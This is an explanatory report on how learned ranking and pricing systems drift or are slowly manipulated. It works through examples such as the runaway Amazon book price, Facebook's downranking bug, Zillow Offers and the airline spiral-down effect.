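# Slow drift and undetected manipulation in learned ranking and pricing systems, compared with overt failures

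## How ranking and pricing systems learn, and what it means for them to drift

Ranking systems are computer programs that select and order what a person sees online, such as posts in a social media feed, search results, films on a streaming homepage, or advertisements beside an article. Pricing systems set what a customer pays for a product or what an advertiser pays for a place on the page. Large systems of both kinds mostly learn from data. Engineers fit a statistical model to records of past behaviour, use its estimates for the next round of decisions, and then fit it again with the results, instead of writing the rules for each decision by hand.

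Ranking and pricing systems can go wrong suddenly or gradually. An overt failure, such as a search page that returns nothing, is an error so large and sudden that users or staff notice it, or it shows up in the accounts, soon after it begins. Drift is a gradual change in what a system does, or in what it effectively optimises, through steps too small to stand out. Slow manipulation is drift that someone causes on purpose, from inside or outside the company. Following each type of system through one round of learning helps show where either could enter.

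### One round of a ranking system

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommender systems, divides recommendation into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation makes a quick, rough selection from a pool that can contain billions of items. Ranking gives each candidate a numerical score, and re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary aims such as variety. On X, the candidates come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from the rest of the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* estimates that a few hundred candidates typically reach the ranking stage on a large platform.

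For each of those few hundred, a model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. A common design multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The formula that Twitter published in 2023 has this form, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Changing the weights can change the ranking, as an invented example shows. If a click counts 1 and a comment counts 10, an article with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30. A second article, with a 10% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a comment, scores 0.40 and ranks first. If an engineer cuts the comment weight to 4, the scores become 0.24 and 0.22 and the order flips, even though readers behave as before and the predictions are still accurate.

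The platform then logs whether the user scrolls, clicks or leaves, and the next version of the model is trained on those logs. *DRanker* (2026) describes the ranking model behind the Disney+ homepage, which estimates an engagement score and the expected length of engagement for every candidate title. A daily process collects viewers' interactions, and engineers retrain the model frequently during the week on hundreds of millions of examples covering several months.

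The objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to increase, such as the weighted sum above. A proxy is a measurable signal that they use in place of what they want, as when a click stands in for a reader's interest. Proxies are hard to avoid. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people come back next year, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's guide, there is no good way to connect such distant results to the choice of one post for one user at one moment. Engagement (clicks, likes, viewing time) supplies feedback on every post, but that feedback is ambiguous. Moehring and colleagues note that people comment both on things they like and on things they dislike, so a count of comments alone does not separate the two.

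In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data it next learns from. A film at the top of the page gets more plays partly because it is at the top, and those plays raise its score in the next model. Pinterest's engineers report in *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) that they saw the model in use dramatically influence the training examples for its successors. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca warn in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that this loop compounds even small distortions over time.

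### One round of a pricing system

Pricing follows the same circle in a simpler form. Den Boer and Zwart, in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories*, propose a strategy that a shop manager could follow by hand. Whenever the price can change, the manager estimates demand from past sales, sets the price that would be best if the estimate were correct, and keeps it until the next decision. Specialists call this certainty equivalence. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, report that many firms price in roughly this way, refitting a demand curve as sales accumulate.

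Suppose a shop has sold 60 units at a price of 20 and 40 units at a price of 30. The straight line through those points is

sales = 100 − 2 × price

and revenue, price times sales, is highest on that line at a price of 25, where the forecast is 50 units. The shop charges 25 and sells only 44. A new line of best fit through all three points is 98 − 2 × price, which puts the best price at 24.50. The shop charges that, observes sales again, and refits. Nobody has to approve a change of 50 cents, and in most shops nobody would remark on it.

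Pricing has this loop too, since each price determines which point on the demand curve the shop observes next. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a study of a program that sets prices and advertising bids together, finds that certainty equivalence does well wherever the program's own decisions keep producing informative data. With limited stock they often do, because the best price changes as the stock runs down, so the shop tries different prices without deliberately experimenting. But an advertising bid of zero brings in no clicks, so the program learns nothing more about what clicks are worth, and a mistaken zero can persist.

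Real systems add a good deal to the sketch. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe the one that Zalando, an online fashion retailer with around 600,000 products to price at any time, uses for its sales campaigns. A model forecasts the daily sales of each article at each possible discount. The system caps the forecast at the stock on hand, allows for returns and tax, and derives two figures: the revenue from the sale, and a long-term profit that adds what the leftover stock should earn later. An optimiser then picks the discount that maximises

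long-term profit + α × revenue

where α is a number that the company's staff choose after comparing the forecast results of several values. A higher α produces deeper discounts, more revenue now and less profit over time. The company treats long-term profit as a proxy for good stock management, so even a carefully explicit objective contains a stand-in. It also has a dial, and a retailer that turned such a dial up slightly before every sale would end with a different pricing policy without ever having adopted one.

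### How a company tells that something has changed

Any claim of change needs a baseline, the earlier values to which a current measurement is compared. A fixed baseline stays at one point in time, while a rolling baseline moves forward. Suppose an advertiser's cost per click, the amount it pays each time a user clicks its advertisement, is $1.04 this week, averaged $1.03 over the previous four weeks, and was $0.80 two years ago. The cost has risen about 1% against the rolling four-week baseline and 30% against the fixed baseline from two years ago.

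Noise is the ordinary variation in a measurement from day to day or week to week. If a cost per click swings by 3% from one week to the next for no lasting reason, a lasting rise of 1% is easy to miss.

Companies deal with noise by running A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a system over the same period. A news site might show a new ranking to a random half of its visitors and the old one to the rest, so that an election or a public holiday affects both halves alike. Pricing teams also run A/B tests. Birr and colleagues ran 23 across 12 markets and found about 6% more profit than under the previous mixture of manual and algorithmic pricing, with sales and revenue roughly unchanged.

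A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on an old or neutral version for a long time, for comparison. For years, Twitter kept a holdout of users who did not get the personalised feed. According to Moehring and colleagues, many experiments last days or weeks, and a platform may make dozens or hundreds of changes a year to its recommendation algorithms. An A/B test measures the effect of one of those changes, while a holdout that predates them all measures their combined effect. If a hundred changes each raise some quantity by 0.1%, the total increase is about 10.5%, even if no single test showed anything of interest.

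### Four things that go by the name of drift

Machine-learning researchers use "drift" more broadly than the definition above, to mean at least four different things. A news site can illustrate the differences.

The inputs may change. An election fills the site with political stories while readers' tastes stay as they were. Or the relation between inputs and outcomes may change: the mix of stories is the same as last year, but readers have tired of politics and click on it less. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, expresses the split in one line. With X for the inputs (the story, the reader, the time of day) and y for the outcome (a click or none),

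P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

so either factor on the right can shift, and in many applications both shift together. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) uses much the same news example, and applies the field's usual labels: "virtual" drift for the changed supply of articles, "real" drift for the changed interests.

Drift has no settled definition. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) reports that practitioners disagree about how to define its types. *DenDrift* (2021), which covers monitoring networked computers, counts abrupt changes as drift alongside gradual and incremental ones, but this report uses the word only for gradual change. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) excludes foreseeable changes, such as the yearly rise in coat sales before winter. It adds that detecting a change is inherently difficult,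 and often subjective, because the true process behind the data is unknown.

For the news site, new stories and new tastes are mostly a maintenance problem. Fresh logs contain both, and a model retrained on them catches up after some delay. Retraining does not help when the effective objective, which is what the system increases in practice, moves away from the intended one. For example, the site's owner might want satisfied readers and use clicks as the proxy. Over two years the staff approve eighty small changes that each raise clicks a little, and by the end the front page favours stories that people open and regret opening. The fresh logs are full of clicks on those stories. The model may even predict clicks better than it ever did, so a check of its accuracy would not reveal the problem. The closest concept in the technical literature may be the "criterion drift" of *Understanding Continual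 Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), a change that stems from the algorithm's own choices and not from the data.

Finally, somebody may change the effective objective on purpose. A publisher outside the company can pay for false clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues write that the rewards for early engagement help explain click farms and the use of bots to simulate interest. A manager inside the company can raise the weight on advertising revenue a little every month. The logs might look the same as they would after an accidental change, but a person who knows how large a change attracts attention can make smaller ones, and can adapt when the company changes its checks.

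The subject here is accidental or deliberate shifts in a system's effective objective. Changes in inputs and tastes still matter because they can cause such shifts. For example, if clicks begin to track satisfaction less closely, a formula that no one has changed starts to serve a different purpose.

### Whose aim the system has left

Whether a system in this state is corrupted depends on whose aim it is judged against, and the owner, the user and the paying customer may have different aims. False clicks bought by a publisher defeat both the owner's aim and the reader's. A slow rise in prices that customers tolerate is a loss to them but may be what the owner wanted. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that social media companies tune their feeds for the attention they can sell, which makes the feeds "good for advertisers first and users second".

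One standard on the user's side is what Moehring and colleagues call long-term user value, meaning outcomes that fit people's considered, forward-looking preferences rather than their momentary impulses. A system has drifted from an aim only if it was once closer to that aim than it is now. A feed that falls short of long-term user value from launch has a design fault, possibly a serious one, but that alone is not drift. Evidence for drift therefore has to include how the system behaved in the past and whose aim it is being judged against.

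### Harm as a rate multiplied by a duration

A simple piece of accounting makes slow and overt failures comparable:

total harm ≈ harm per day × days until correction

An overt pricing error that costs customers $1 million a day for two days costs them $2 million in total. A slow overcharge of only $10,000 a day would cost them $7.3 million if it ran for two years. The time until correction includes the detection delay (the time from the start of a change to the first alarm it causes) and the time people need to find the cause, agree that it is a fault and repair it.

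Drift usually takes time to reach its full daily harm. If the daily overcharge climbs steadily from nothing to $20,000 over the two years, the average is $10,000 and the total is again $7.3 million. If it keeps climbing at the same pace for another two years, both the duration and the average daily overcharge double, so the total quadruples to $29.2 million. This calculation assumes that harm adds up from day to day. Money lost to an overcharge does, but a reader's wasted evenings may not, and some sudden failures do damage that continues after the repair.

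## Failures caught within days, and a ranking fault that lasted six months

The days until correction are the sum of the detection delay, the time to diagnosis and the time to repair. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis means identifying the cause. A shop that finds its takings down 5% has detected a problem, but it may need weeks to learn whether the cause is its pricing program, a new competitor or the weather. The share of time taken by each part differs greatly across four well-documented failures, two in pricing and two in ranking.

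### The $23.7 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992, on Amazon. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes checking the page every day until he worked out what was happening.

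Two independent sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used software to set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Profnath presumably wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if somebody ordered it, so it added a margin and relied on its long record of good ratings to attract buyers anyway.

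Each rule makes sense alone. Together they multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27% a round. Three rounds double the price, since 1.268 × 1.268 × 1.268 ≈ 2.04. The recorded prices bear this out. With profnath at $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gives about $2.198 million, and two rounds later the rules predict $3,536,674. Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds account for the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

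The price was reset about ten days after Eisen first looked. The sellers probably took much longer to notice the problem. The starting price is unknown, but if it was near $106 and each program repriced once a day, the price took about 41 days to reach $1.73 million. The two programs may therefore have been raising each other's prices for seven weeks before either seller looked. The price would have passed $1,000 after about ten days, and a simple rule requiring a person to approve any book price of $1,000 or more would have stopped it there. Eisen notes that neither program had such a check.

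The reset may not have fixed the problem. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported that the new book was listed at $976.98 six days later and that Eisen thought the price was climbing again. Neither Amazon nor the sellers answered CNN's questions, so it remains unclear whether anyone changed the rules or only the prices.

Both programs followed fixed rules rather than a model fitted to past sales, so the feedback loop involved no learning. The same multiplication occurs, however, wherever each round starts from the previous round's result.

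### The same loop with a smaller multiplier

Engineers call the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a quantity its gain. With a gain of g,

price after n rounds = starting price × gⁿ

The price grows without limit if the gain per round is above 1, shrinks towards zero if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. At the fly book's gain, 30 rounds multiply the price by about 1,250.

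Suppose the programs and their flaw had been the same, but bordeebook had asked for 0.37% more than profnath instead of 27% more. The gain would have been 0.9983 × 1.0037, or about 1.002. A $50 book would cost $50.10 the next day, about $53 after 30 days (a 6% rise), and about $72 after 180 days (a 43% rise). The price would double in a little under a year.

The $1,000 check would be of little use against this version. A book that starts at $100 reaches the limit in ten days at a gain of 1.268, but takes just over three years at 1.002. For many prices, a daily rise of 0.2% is also hard to distinguish from noise, though the 43% rise is obvious against a fixed baseline from six months earlier.

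In real markets, buyers go elsewhere and rivals undercut, and the formula does not include these effects. But at a gain of 1.002, sales would also fall gradually, and a seller could attribute the decline to the season or to an ageing title.

### Violent videos on Instagram

Reels is Instagram's feed of short recommended videos. On Tuesday 25 February 2025, many users complained of a stream of clips showing people being beaten or killed, Duffy reported for CNN in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*. Instagram had labelled many of the clips as sensitive. *Meta fixes error that flooded Instagram Reels with violent videos* (Reuters, 2025) reports that complaints came from around the world, including from people who had turned on the setting meant to filter out such material.

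By Thursday Meta, Instagram's owner, had apologised and announced a fix. Detection therefore took hours, or a day at most, and repair took about two days. Meta said that an error had caused some users to see videos that Instagram should not have recommended, but it did not give the cause of the error or the number of people affected. Its engineers presumably found the cause in those two days, or at least a change they could undo, but outsiders cannot tell which.

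Users could detect the error because it was obvious on a single screen. A person who has asked for a filtered feed and sees a killing does not need a baseline or statistics to know something is wrong. The company then learned from the volume of complaints that the problem was widespread.

CBS News, which dates the incident to 26 February, looked at what remained after the fix. Between February and April 2025, its reporters identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence as short meme videos, some of them paid by advertisers whom Meta had banned. Such material was still easy to find. Meta's two-day repair had therefore dealt with a burst on top of a steady supply, which had caused no comparable alarm. CBS News had no earlier count for comparison, so its findings are not evidence of drift.

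### Zillow's houses

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses for cash, renovating them and reselling them under the name Zillow Offers. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on accurately predicting house prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

The fullest public account of the pricing comes from a shareholder lawsuit, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). Zillow started with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a house's current value, and a pricing expert adjusted it. Further models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, and Zillow then made an offer. In February 2021, the company stopped using the expert for initial offers in some markets.

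Early in 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted. Former employees say the company missed its buying targets, but the houses it did buy sold for more than planned. Zillow wanted its result per house to stay within 2 percentage points of zero, in either direction. In the second quarter the result was a gain of 5.76 points, nearly three times that limit. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told a conference that September that rising prices explained a good part of the gain. The second-quarter figures therefore already showed a miss, but it was profitable, and Zillow went on to buy houses faster.

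Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 18 October it said that it had paused new purchases, and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 31 October analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow was listing many of its houses for less than it had paid. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each house bought in the third quarter, because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

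The case falls between the fast failures and the slow ones because of how long it takes to notice a wrong price. A book listed at $1.7 million is visibly wrong the same day, but a buyer who pays $31,000 too much for a house in July finds out in the autumn, when the house comes up for sale. The public finds out when the quarterly accounts appear. If the overpaying began in late May or June, as the shareholders allege, the accounts revealed it about five months later. The KeyBanc analysts identified it two days before the accounts appeared by comparing purchase prices with asking prices.

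The accounts showed the loss but not its cause. Barton said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. The shareholders blame people more than the model. They allege that Zillow, behind its competitors and short of its targets, started Project Ketchup, in which managers added "overlays" to the offers that the algorithm and the analysts had produced. The 2022 order gives an average of 4% to 8% for these additions between early summer and August. The court's later *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) gives a maximum of 7%. Average quarterly purchases rose from 1,823 to 7,359. The shareholders also allege that Zillow put so much pressure on its renovation contractors that some refused work, which left homes it had bought waiting for repairs.

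None of this has been proven. In 2022 the court was deciding whether the suit could go ahead, so it had to take the complaint's facts as true. Zillow answered that the overlays were no different in kind from other adjustments to its pricing models, and that it was meeting existing demand. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, let the investors continue as a class, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027, nearly six years after the write-down.

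The two explanations call for different remedies. Barton said the forecast was not good enough for the job. According to the shareholders, Zillow had in effect stopped aiming for a narrow margin on each house and was aiming for a large number of houses, so it would have overruled a better forecast too. Either explanation would produce the same $304 million loss in the accounts. The size of that loss was itself partly a prediction. Three months later, Zillow Group (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining houses faster, and on better terms per house, than it had projected.

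### Facebook's downranking fault

Facebook leaves some posts up but places them lower in the News Feed so that fewer people see them, which it calls downranking. It downranks posts that come close to breaking its rules, posts that its software suspects of breaking them but no person has yet reviewed, and posts from accounts that repeatedly share claims outside fact-checkers have found to be false.

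In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a sudden surge of misinformation in the feed. The ranking system was distributing posts from repeat sources of misinformation instead of demoting them, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided by itself after a few weeks, then flared up several times until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years. From October to March the system also failed to demote probable nudity and violence, as well as Russian state media, which Facebook had just promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine.

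All of this comes from an internal report that the public knows only through The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022). The report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". That figure describes how much of the feed the fault could reach, not how many bad posts people saw. Gizmodo's *Oopsies* gave it as half of all users rather than half of all views. Facebook gave the incident its second-highest level of urgency, one step below that of a global outage.

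Meta confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected inconsistencies in downranking on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He said engineers had traced the cause to a software bug and fixed it, and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. He also argued that only a very small number of posts are eligible for downranking. Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that Osborne offered no data to support this.

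A 30% rise in views of posts from repeat offenders can be a small increase in total views. If these posts normally received one in every thousand views (an invented figure), a 30% rise would take them to 1.3 in every thousand. That would be a large change to anyone studying those posts, but invisible on a chart of all News Feed views. Neither Meta nor The Verge has published the number of extra views, which would settle how much harm the fault did.

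According to both accounts, the engineers detected the problem early. They noticed the surge in October, apparently soon after it started, but took months to diagnose it. The Verge's headline rounds the episode to six months, though the time from an unspecified day in October to 11 March is between 131 and 161 days.

The dates suggest why the search was so hard. Engineers who see a sudden surge usually look first at what changed just before it. The faulty code was about two years old, so two years of later changes looked more likely to be the cause. Something in October 2021 must have triggered the old bug, but neither Meta nor The Verge has said what. The surges also came and went, so one that faded after an attempted fix might have faded anyway. And Facebook could not fix the problem by going back to the previous week's version, which also contained the bug.

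This was a software fault with a sudden effect, so it was not drift. The Verge's reporter saw no sign of malicious intent, and the fault differed in this way from the new ranking objective that Facebook adopted deliberately in 2018. The sudden effect helped the engineers because it gave them a surge with a date to start from. If the same 30% had arrived over two years, at about 1% a month, there would have been no surge to investigate, and the search for the cause could hardly have begun in October 2021.

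### The four cases side by side

Outsiders spotted the book and the violent videos because the problems were obvious on screen. But a Facebook user who sees a misleading post cannot tell that it should have ranked forty places lower, and only someone counting views across the whole platform could see the rise in views of such posts. Zillow's overpayments were similarly impossible to spot one house at a time, since a single bad purchase may be bad luck.

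These cases are a biased sample. Each became public because somebody noticed it, and each contained a jump of some kind. They cannot show how long a fault lasts when it never produces a jump. The times in the table are estimates where the companies did not give dates.

| | Amazon book (2011) | Instagram Reels (2025) | Zillow Offers (2021) | Facebook downranking (2019–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
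| Size | 27% a round, up to $23.7 million | Violent videos in the feeds of an undisclosed number of users | $304 million write-down; $240–265 million more expected | Up to 30% more views for repeat misinformation offenders |
| Onset | Unknown; perhaps seven weeks before the peak | Sudden | Over one summer | Bug in 2019; sudden effect in October 2021 |
| Who noticed | A would-be buyer | Users | Bank analysts and the company's accounts | Facebook's engineers |
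| Time to detection | Perhaps six weeks | A day at most | About five months, if the shareholders are right about the start | About two years from the bug; apparently short from its first visible effect |
| Time to diagnosis | A few days, by Eisen | Not disclosed | Still in dispute; trial set for September 2027 | 131 to 161 days, including repair |
| Time to repair | Prices reset about ten days after Eisen's first look; rules possibly unchanged | About two days from the first complaints | No repair; Zillow closed the programme | Fixed on 11 March 2022; not known separately from diagnosis |

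## How a system that learns from its own results moves off course

A learning system can drift without a bug, an attacker or any change in its customers if its decisions determine which data it collects and its model does not account for this. Researchers have worked out the mechanism most fully for airline tickets, where it slowly lowers an airline's revenue while the forecasting software runs as designed.

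### Seats held back for full-fare passengers

An airline sells much the same seat at several prices. If it fills the plane early with cheap tickets, it has no seats left for late bookers who would have paid more, so it reserves some for them at full fare. The number of seats it reserves is called the protection level.

A rule that Littlewood published in 1972 sets this number when there are two fares. The airline should hold back one more seat as long as the full fare, multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at that fare, is more than the low fare. If the full fare is 1 and the low fare is 0.7, the airline keeps reserving seats until the chance of selling the next one falls to 70%. With H(L) for the probability that full-fare demand is L seats or fewer, the protection level L solves

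H(L) = 1 − (low fare ÷ full fare)

The airline has to estimate H, typically from past full-fare sales. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how this can go wrong through the spiral-down effect. Some passengers would pay the full fare but buy a cheap ticket if there is one. The airline's records do not show that they would have paid more, so its forecast of full-fare demand is too low. It then protects fewer seats on the next flight, which puts more cheap tickets on sale, and even fewer people pay the full fare.

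An earlier conference paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello's *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2004), sets out the model with three types of traveller. Some buy only full-fare tickets, some buy only cheap ones, and flexible travellers buy either but prefer the cheap ones. The airline sells cheap tickets until only L seats are left, and from then on sells only at the full fare. Its full-fare sales on a flight are therefore

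X = early full-fare-only buyers + min(L, later travellers willing to pay the full fare)

After each flight, the airline adds X to its records, re-estimates H, and applies Littlewood's rule to get the next protection level, L. But X depends on L. The protection level tends to fall whenever the rule, applied to the sales that result from protecting L seats, gives a number below L.

In the paper's numerical example, a plane has 100 seats, the fares are 1 and 0.7, and an average of 50 travellers of each of three types ask for tickets. Those who buy only at the low fare come first, then the flexible travellers, then those who buy only at the full fare. The airline's model leaves out the flexible travellers and assumes 75 customers for each fare. Littlewood's rule then gives a protection level of 70, while the best level is 95.

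A simplified calculation shows what is at stake. If exactly 50 of each type turned up, revenue in units of the full fare would be

0.7 × (100 − L) + L = 70 + 0.3 × L

Protecting 70 seats, as the wrong model recommends, would earn 91, a tolerable loss compared with the 98.5 from protecting 95. When Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that updated the protection level from its own sales, the level fell from 100 to the worst possible value, which by the formula above is zero seats, with revenue of 70. The airline would have done better to keep protecting 70 seats. The simulations followed the decline over as many as 2,000 departures, or about five and a half years of a daily flight.

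In this example, almost all full-fare tickets come from the protected seats, so the sales record can easily show that the airline protected too many seats but hardly ever that it protected too few. This biases the estimate in one direction, and collecting more data makes the decisions worse.

The paper's other examples show what the decline depends on. If no travellers are flexible, all the cheap-fare customers come first, and the airline counts everyone who wants a full-fare ticket, including those it turns away, then the count does not depend on L and Littlewood's rule works as intended. If some travellers are flexible, the count depends on L even when the airline records the people it turned away. If the airline counts only sales, the count depends on L even with no flexible travellers. This dependence does not always cause a decline. Kleywegt and colleagues describe theorems in which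 the protection level converges, in many cases downward.

The assumption that each fare has its own separate customers was never quite true, and it became much less so as low-cost airlines spread cheap tickets with few restrictions. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still treats this assumption as the main limitation of the classical models. According to Kleywegt and colleagues, some practitioners already knew of the spiral-down effect in 2004. But *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis, reports that revenue managers were usually unaware of it. The evidence for the effect is mathematical analysis and simulation, which show that it can happen but not how much money airlines have lost to it.

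The same thing can happen in shops. A shop that sells out of bread at noon has a record of how much it sold, but not of how much it could have sold by evening. If it bases tomorrow's order on today's sales, it will order too little and sell out again. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of such orders and found that the stock level deteriorated systematically once the shop had run out. They call this outcome unrealistic because any stock manager would step in and correct the forecast, but a manager can do that only after noticing the decline.

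### The same error at a tenth of the speed

The size of an error is separate from the speed at which it grows. Suppose an airline protects 40 seats on a weekly flight, full-fare sales always come to 90% of the protected seats, and the airline uses each week's sales as the next week's protection level. The level goes from 40 to 36 to 32.4 and falls by more than half in seven weeks, which is fast enough that somebody would probably ask why.

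Now suppose the airline gives the new figure a weight of only 0.1 and keeps 0.9 of the old level:

next level = 0.9 × old level + 0.1 × (0.9 × old level) = 0.99 × old level

The level goes from 40 to 39.6 to 39.2. It falls by 1% a week instead of 10%, and takes about 69 weeks to halve. In the terms used for the fly book, the gain has changed from 0.9 to 0.99. The error in the data is the same, and both versions approach zero if nobody intervenes.

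Forecasters use a low weight because a single week's sales are noisy, and a protection level that jumped after every flight would be useless for planning. But the smoothing also makes the decline much harder to see, since a fall of 0.4 seats is small compared with weekly sales that commonly vary by about six.

The slower version can also do more damage. If the airline notices only when the level has halved, the fast version will have released about 92 seats in total to the cheap fare over seven flights, and the slow version about 780 over 69 flights.

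### Recommenders learn only about what they show

Recommenders have a similar gap in their data, since users cannot click on items the system did not show them. As De Pasquale and colleagues point out, a user with no record of watching a video may dislike it or may never have come across it.

In another invented example, two songs are equally good, and one listener in ten plays either song when it appears. A platform shows each song 100 times, and by chance song A gets 12 plays and song B gets 8. A recommender that always picks the song with the better record now shows only A. With more showings, A's record settles at its true rate of 10%, which still beats B's 8%. B's record stays at 8% because the platform never shows it again. The recommender's predictions about the song it shows are accurate, so comparing them with its logs reveals no error.

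In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated many rounds of this loop with 100 artificial users whose tastes were fixed. In each round, every user picked one item, based partly on what they knew of their own tastes and partly on the item's position in the list. The researchers tested several common types of recommender, a random one, and an ideal one that knew each user's true preferences. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and observed another 50. In the other, they retrained it in each of 90 rounds.

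They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how far their choices overlapped:

overlap = items that both users chose ÷ items that either user chose

Some overlap in users' choices is healthy, because people with similar tastes like similar things, so the test was whether the overlap exceeded that under the ideal recommender. After a single training, the excess was mild and soon disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much users benefited from the items. Users who benefited less from the system generally had choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour.

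Engineers often test a new recommender by checking its predictions against logs from the existing system. Chaney and colleagues also warn that this test favours models similar to the one that produced the logs, so a recommender that has drifted can make its replacement look worse than it is.

In that simulation tastes stay put and only behaviour changes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, consider a second loop in which seeing an item changes how much a person likes it. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest in an item after one more showing is

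new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

The factor 1 + k is again a gain. If k is above zero, showing the item reinforces the interest, which moves away from its balance point at an accelerating rate. If k is between −2 and zero, for instance because people tire of the item, the interest settles down.

Their main theorems allow for chance. They call an interest weakly degenerate if its distance from its starting point eventually exceeds any limit, and strongly degenerate if, for every limit, it eventually moves past that limit and stays there. If the system keeps showing an item forever, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps have a maximum size, and that very high interest rises, and very low interest falls, by at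 least some fixed amount on average. Under those conditions, the designer can control only how fast the interest degenerates, unless the system stops showing the item.

In an accompanying simulation, a recommender chose five of 100 items for one user in each of 5,000 rounds. Each click slightly raised or lowered the user's interest. Every recommender except the random one quickly narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. More accurate recommenders narrowed faster, and one that knew the user's current interests exactly narrowed sooner than two that had to learn them by trial and error.

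Both studies are simulations or theory, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Real interests do not grow without limit, and the theorems do not establish which real tastes grow with exposure and which wear out. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes a person's interest directly, so a platform would need a proxy to study this. Getting evidence from a live system requires changing what people see and tracking what the system does next.

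### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports such an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night scrolling, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the ranking system added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and removed it once one of the videos had appeared in the user's feed. The other 90% got the ordinary ranking.

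The researchers followed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. These averages include treated users who never saw a reminder. If all the extra night-time use came from those who saw one because of the bonus, their night-time use rose by about 93%. This probably overstates the effect, because it compares their extra viewing with the average user's night-time viewing, and people awake at 3 a.m. presumably watch more at night than average.

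Overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and then the researchers could no longer distinguish the increase from zero. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The bonus had moved at most one video into a treated user's feed, which on this platform averages about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, much as the platform in the example never learned about song B. When the campaign showed these users more of it, they responded, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. In the following eight weeks, games, anime and sport took up a larger share of the treated group's recommendations, and books and news a smaller one. The shifts were small; games, for instance, rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, a relative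 increase of 3.9%.

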